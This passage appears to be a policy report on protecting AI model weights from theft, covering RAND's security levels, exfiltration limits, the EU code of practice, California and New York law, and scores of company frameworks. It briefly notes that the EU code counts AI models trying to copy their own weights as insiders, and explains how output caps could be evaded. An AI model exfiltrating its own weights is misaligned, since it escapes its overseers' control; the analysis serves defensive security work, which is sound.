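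Higher levels also require more staff. Level 3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, and level 4 requires about 100 people. In the 300-person laboratory from the earlier examples, the security team would make up at least 8% of the staff at level 3 and about a third at level 4.

Levels 3, 4 and 5 also require two, four and eight independent layers of defence respectively, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If the layers were completely independent and an attacker had a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through all of them would be 1% for two layers and 0.01% for four, but layers that share an administrator can fail together.

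RAND's security levels cover only theft. Its report excludes poisoned training data and most other forms of sabotage, so reaching a high level is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model.

### Who may read the weights at each level

The pre-training engineer at the small laboratory wants to inspect checkpoint 41, a file of 1 terabyte.

At level 1, an employee needs a role that permits access and a second proof of identity to open the file. She may download it to her work laptop because the laboratory trusts her to keep it on the laboratory's devices and networks. The log records that her account opened the file.

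At RAND's security level 2, the model weights have to stay on a server, and a researcher has to use her hardware key again if more than about a minute has passed since her last login. The whole development team may still have access. Researchers can copy the weights to another server, but the same rules apply there, and the laboratory has to block copies that break the rules or search for them.

Level 3 brings the biggest change, because even authorised people may no longer read the file in a way that makes copying easy. The laboratory can give the engineer access in three ways:

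1. She calls functions that the security team has approved, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
2. She runs any code she likes on a closed server that limits how much data comes out, for example to less than 1% of the file's size per year.
3. She works freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the closed server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Some experts wanted to reduce access to the low tens, but others thought that unnecessary or impractical. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve any copying of the full weights.

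The security team has to check the approved functions carefully. A function that returns the *i*th weight may look harmless, but a program that calls it for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N* copies the entire model.

RAND's example figures for the closed server don't fit together for a model of this size. RAND suggests that each researcher could take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. If *n* people each take *q* bytes a month from a file of *S* bytes, the share that leaves in a year is

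12*nq* / *S*

For checkpoint 41, that is 1.2% with one researcher and 60% with 50, while the suggested limit is 1%. To stay within the limit with 50 researchers, the laboratory would have to restrict each one to about 17 megabytes a month. RAND also advises treating the file as no more than a tenth of its actual size, because a thief could store the numbers less precisely or take only part of the model. The quota would then fall to 1.7 megabytes, which may be too little for some research.

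At level 4 the limit covers every route out of the protected storage, including the model's answers to customers, and the laboratory enforces it with hardware such as low-capacity cables. RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the file's size per year but notes that the figure needs more research. For checkpoint 41 that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 264 words a second at six bytes a word. A chatbot that sends its customers a million words a second would need about 3,800 copies of the model, each with its own limit. A thief who controlled 20 copies could assemble the whole file in a year.

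This helps explain why the experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

At level 5 the engineer enters a guarded area with another authorised person and works on a network with no outside connection. Several people have to approve anything she takes out. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave the network each month, but at that rate someone could still take out all of checkpoint 41 in 20 months. The laboratory therefore depends more on the reviewers than on the cap. To serve customers, the laboratory would put the model in a sealed device that could answer questions and accept fine-tuning but could not release the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

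### Work on level 5 since 2024

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended RAND's five levels from weights to training methods, and groups outside RAND have focused on making level 5 achievable.

The largest of these efforts is the SL5 Task Force, which has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip suppliers (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders, wrote in *Security* that it aimed to make level 5 an option for US laboratories within three years. A first version of a standard followed in May 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue that AI data centres need standards that developers can update and that interfere with work as little as possible.

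*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, a co-author of the RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach level 5. It warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. That would weaken the whole scale, because RAND grades attackers by their resources and abilities. The three researchers who reached OpenAI's code in July 2026 had Claude write the attack that got them in. A small group with such help may be able to do what RAND expected only of higher-grade attackers. RAND's feasibility scores describe 2024, and RAND warned that they could change substantially.

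### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to comply.

The Act applies to every developer that sells such models in the EU, but the code binds only the companies that sign it. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the code may still influence what people expect of developers worldwide.

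Signatories don't have to apply the security commitment to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. The exemption is harder to apply when a private model is worse than the public one at most tasks but better at a dangerous one, because the text does not explain how to compare them.

Each signatory has to name the attackers it intends to stop, and two groups are compulsory:

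- Outsiders without state backing. The code describes them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.
- Insiders. This group includes employees, senior managers and spies who have got themselves hired, as well as AI models that try to copy their own weights. The definition also covers accidental leaks.

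The outside attackers on the compulsory list resemble those in RAND's third security level. The list does not include foreign states, but signatories must add any other attackers they expect.

An appendix then lists measures for protecting unreleased weights:

| Subject | What signatories should do |
|---|---|
| Copies | Keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and raise an alert if somebody copies them to an unmanaged device |
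| Access | Authorise only the people and programs that need it, require multi-factor login, and check the permissions at least every six months |
| Interfaces | Review the software that can reach the weights, limit its output, and restrict how many people can use less protected routes |
| Insiders | Check the backgrounds of people who have or might obtain access, train staff to recognise threats, and test employees' integrity |
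| Sabotage | Check training data for signs of tampering |
| Detection | Monitor devices and networks, with a team to respond to alerts |

The appendix does not explicitly require a log of who reads the weights, which RAND includes at level 1. The register lists where the copies are but not who has opened them. Most signatories presumably keep an access log, since it would be very hard to investigate a theft without one, but the code sets no minimum for what the log contains or how long they keep it.

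Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. They have to justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must also describe their security measures and how far these match guidance such as RAND's.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules for these models took effect. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties are for breaking the Act, so a company cannot avoid them by refusing to sign the code.

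### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law leaves the choice of controls to the company, so a developer could comply by describing a simple system of access roles and logs, as long as it then used that system.

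The obligation to follow the framework gives the law most of its force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a breach of "appropriate access controls" would probably be harder to prove than a breach of "two people approve every request to read the weights".

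California's incident-reporting rules are also narrow on weights. Companies must report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or injury, so they would not have to report a thief who copied a model and kept it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

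People often treat publishing a security practice, following it and having it audited as one obligation, but the texts differ on all three:

| | Publish the practice | Follow it | Have outsiders check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | No | Voluntary | Yes, from level 2 |
| EU code | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Yes, for signatories | Regular security reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate |
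| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |

The EU's condition for outside reviews is weak because the company will probably be the first to decide whether its own expertise is adequate. California requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to have their security audited.

### How the companies' promises score

In a study at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded the published frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

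They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. With *w*ⱼ as the weight of criterion *j* and *s*ᵢⱼ as company *i*'s score on it, this is

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ

where the weights add up to 1. The result was 54%, three times the median. Companies can't easily dismiss the missing commitments as impractical when a competitor has already made them.

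| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The "reducing risks" category includes both measures against weight theft and safeguards against misuse, so the 21% grade covers more than security.

Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" where a company would have to make a costly decision. The EU code also uses "as appropriate" for several of its security measures, including outside reviews and attack tests. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

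The scores are low partly because the companies are compared with airlines and nuclear plants, which have had decades to develop their rules. The researchers accept that a younger industry may score lower. Their criteria also involve judgement, so a difference of a few points between two companies means little.

### Whether a published list proves anything

A high score would still not show that a company's weights are safe, because Stelling and colleagues assessed whether commitments were present in the documents, not how well companies carried them out. A company could score well by describing controls that its employees routinely bypass, or badly because it has excellent controls but a short policy. California's law has a similar weakness, because a regulator who reads that two people approve each request can't tell whether the second person looks at it.

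Companies reply that they can't prove more without helping attackers. RAND agrees that security teams have information they can't responsibly share, and at level 4 it recommends treating significant details of the security system as sensitive. But it also argues that policymakers need enough information to judge a company's defences when a theft could harm the public.

The reply is convincing for details such as decoy files and alarm thresholds, but much less so for controls that don't depend on secrecy, such as hardware keys, whose specifications are public. A company would give an attacker little help by saying whether access expires, whether a second person approves it and roughly how many people have it.

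Attack tests provide better evidence of performance. At level 3, RAND recommends giving employee logins, the system's design and its code to a highly skilled outside team, which then tries to reach the weights. At level 4, testers start inside the protected storage and try to get data out, while an automated program keeps trying to contact the internet.

Even good results leave a lot of uncertainty. A team with a 26% chance of succeeding on each attempt would still fail ten independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time. An automated program can make thousands of attempts, but it repeats the methods its programmers thought of.

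There is also no agreed way to run or report such tests. Gekker and colleagues surveyed experts, who ranked developing audit protocols seventh in importance and specifications for the most demanding attack tests second in value for money. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells both services, although independent reviewers checked the work for bias.

Under the EU's approach, companies send the details to the AI Office instead of publishing them. Officials can then ask, for example, why one company gives 500 people access to its weights when a competitor manages with 50. This works only if the office has staff who can recognise a weak answer. The office also has to protect its descriptions of several companies' defences, which would be valuable to anyone planning a theft.
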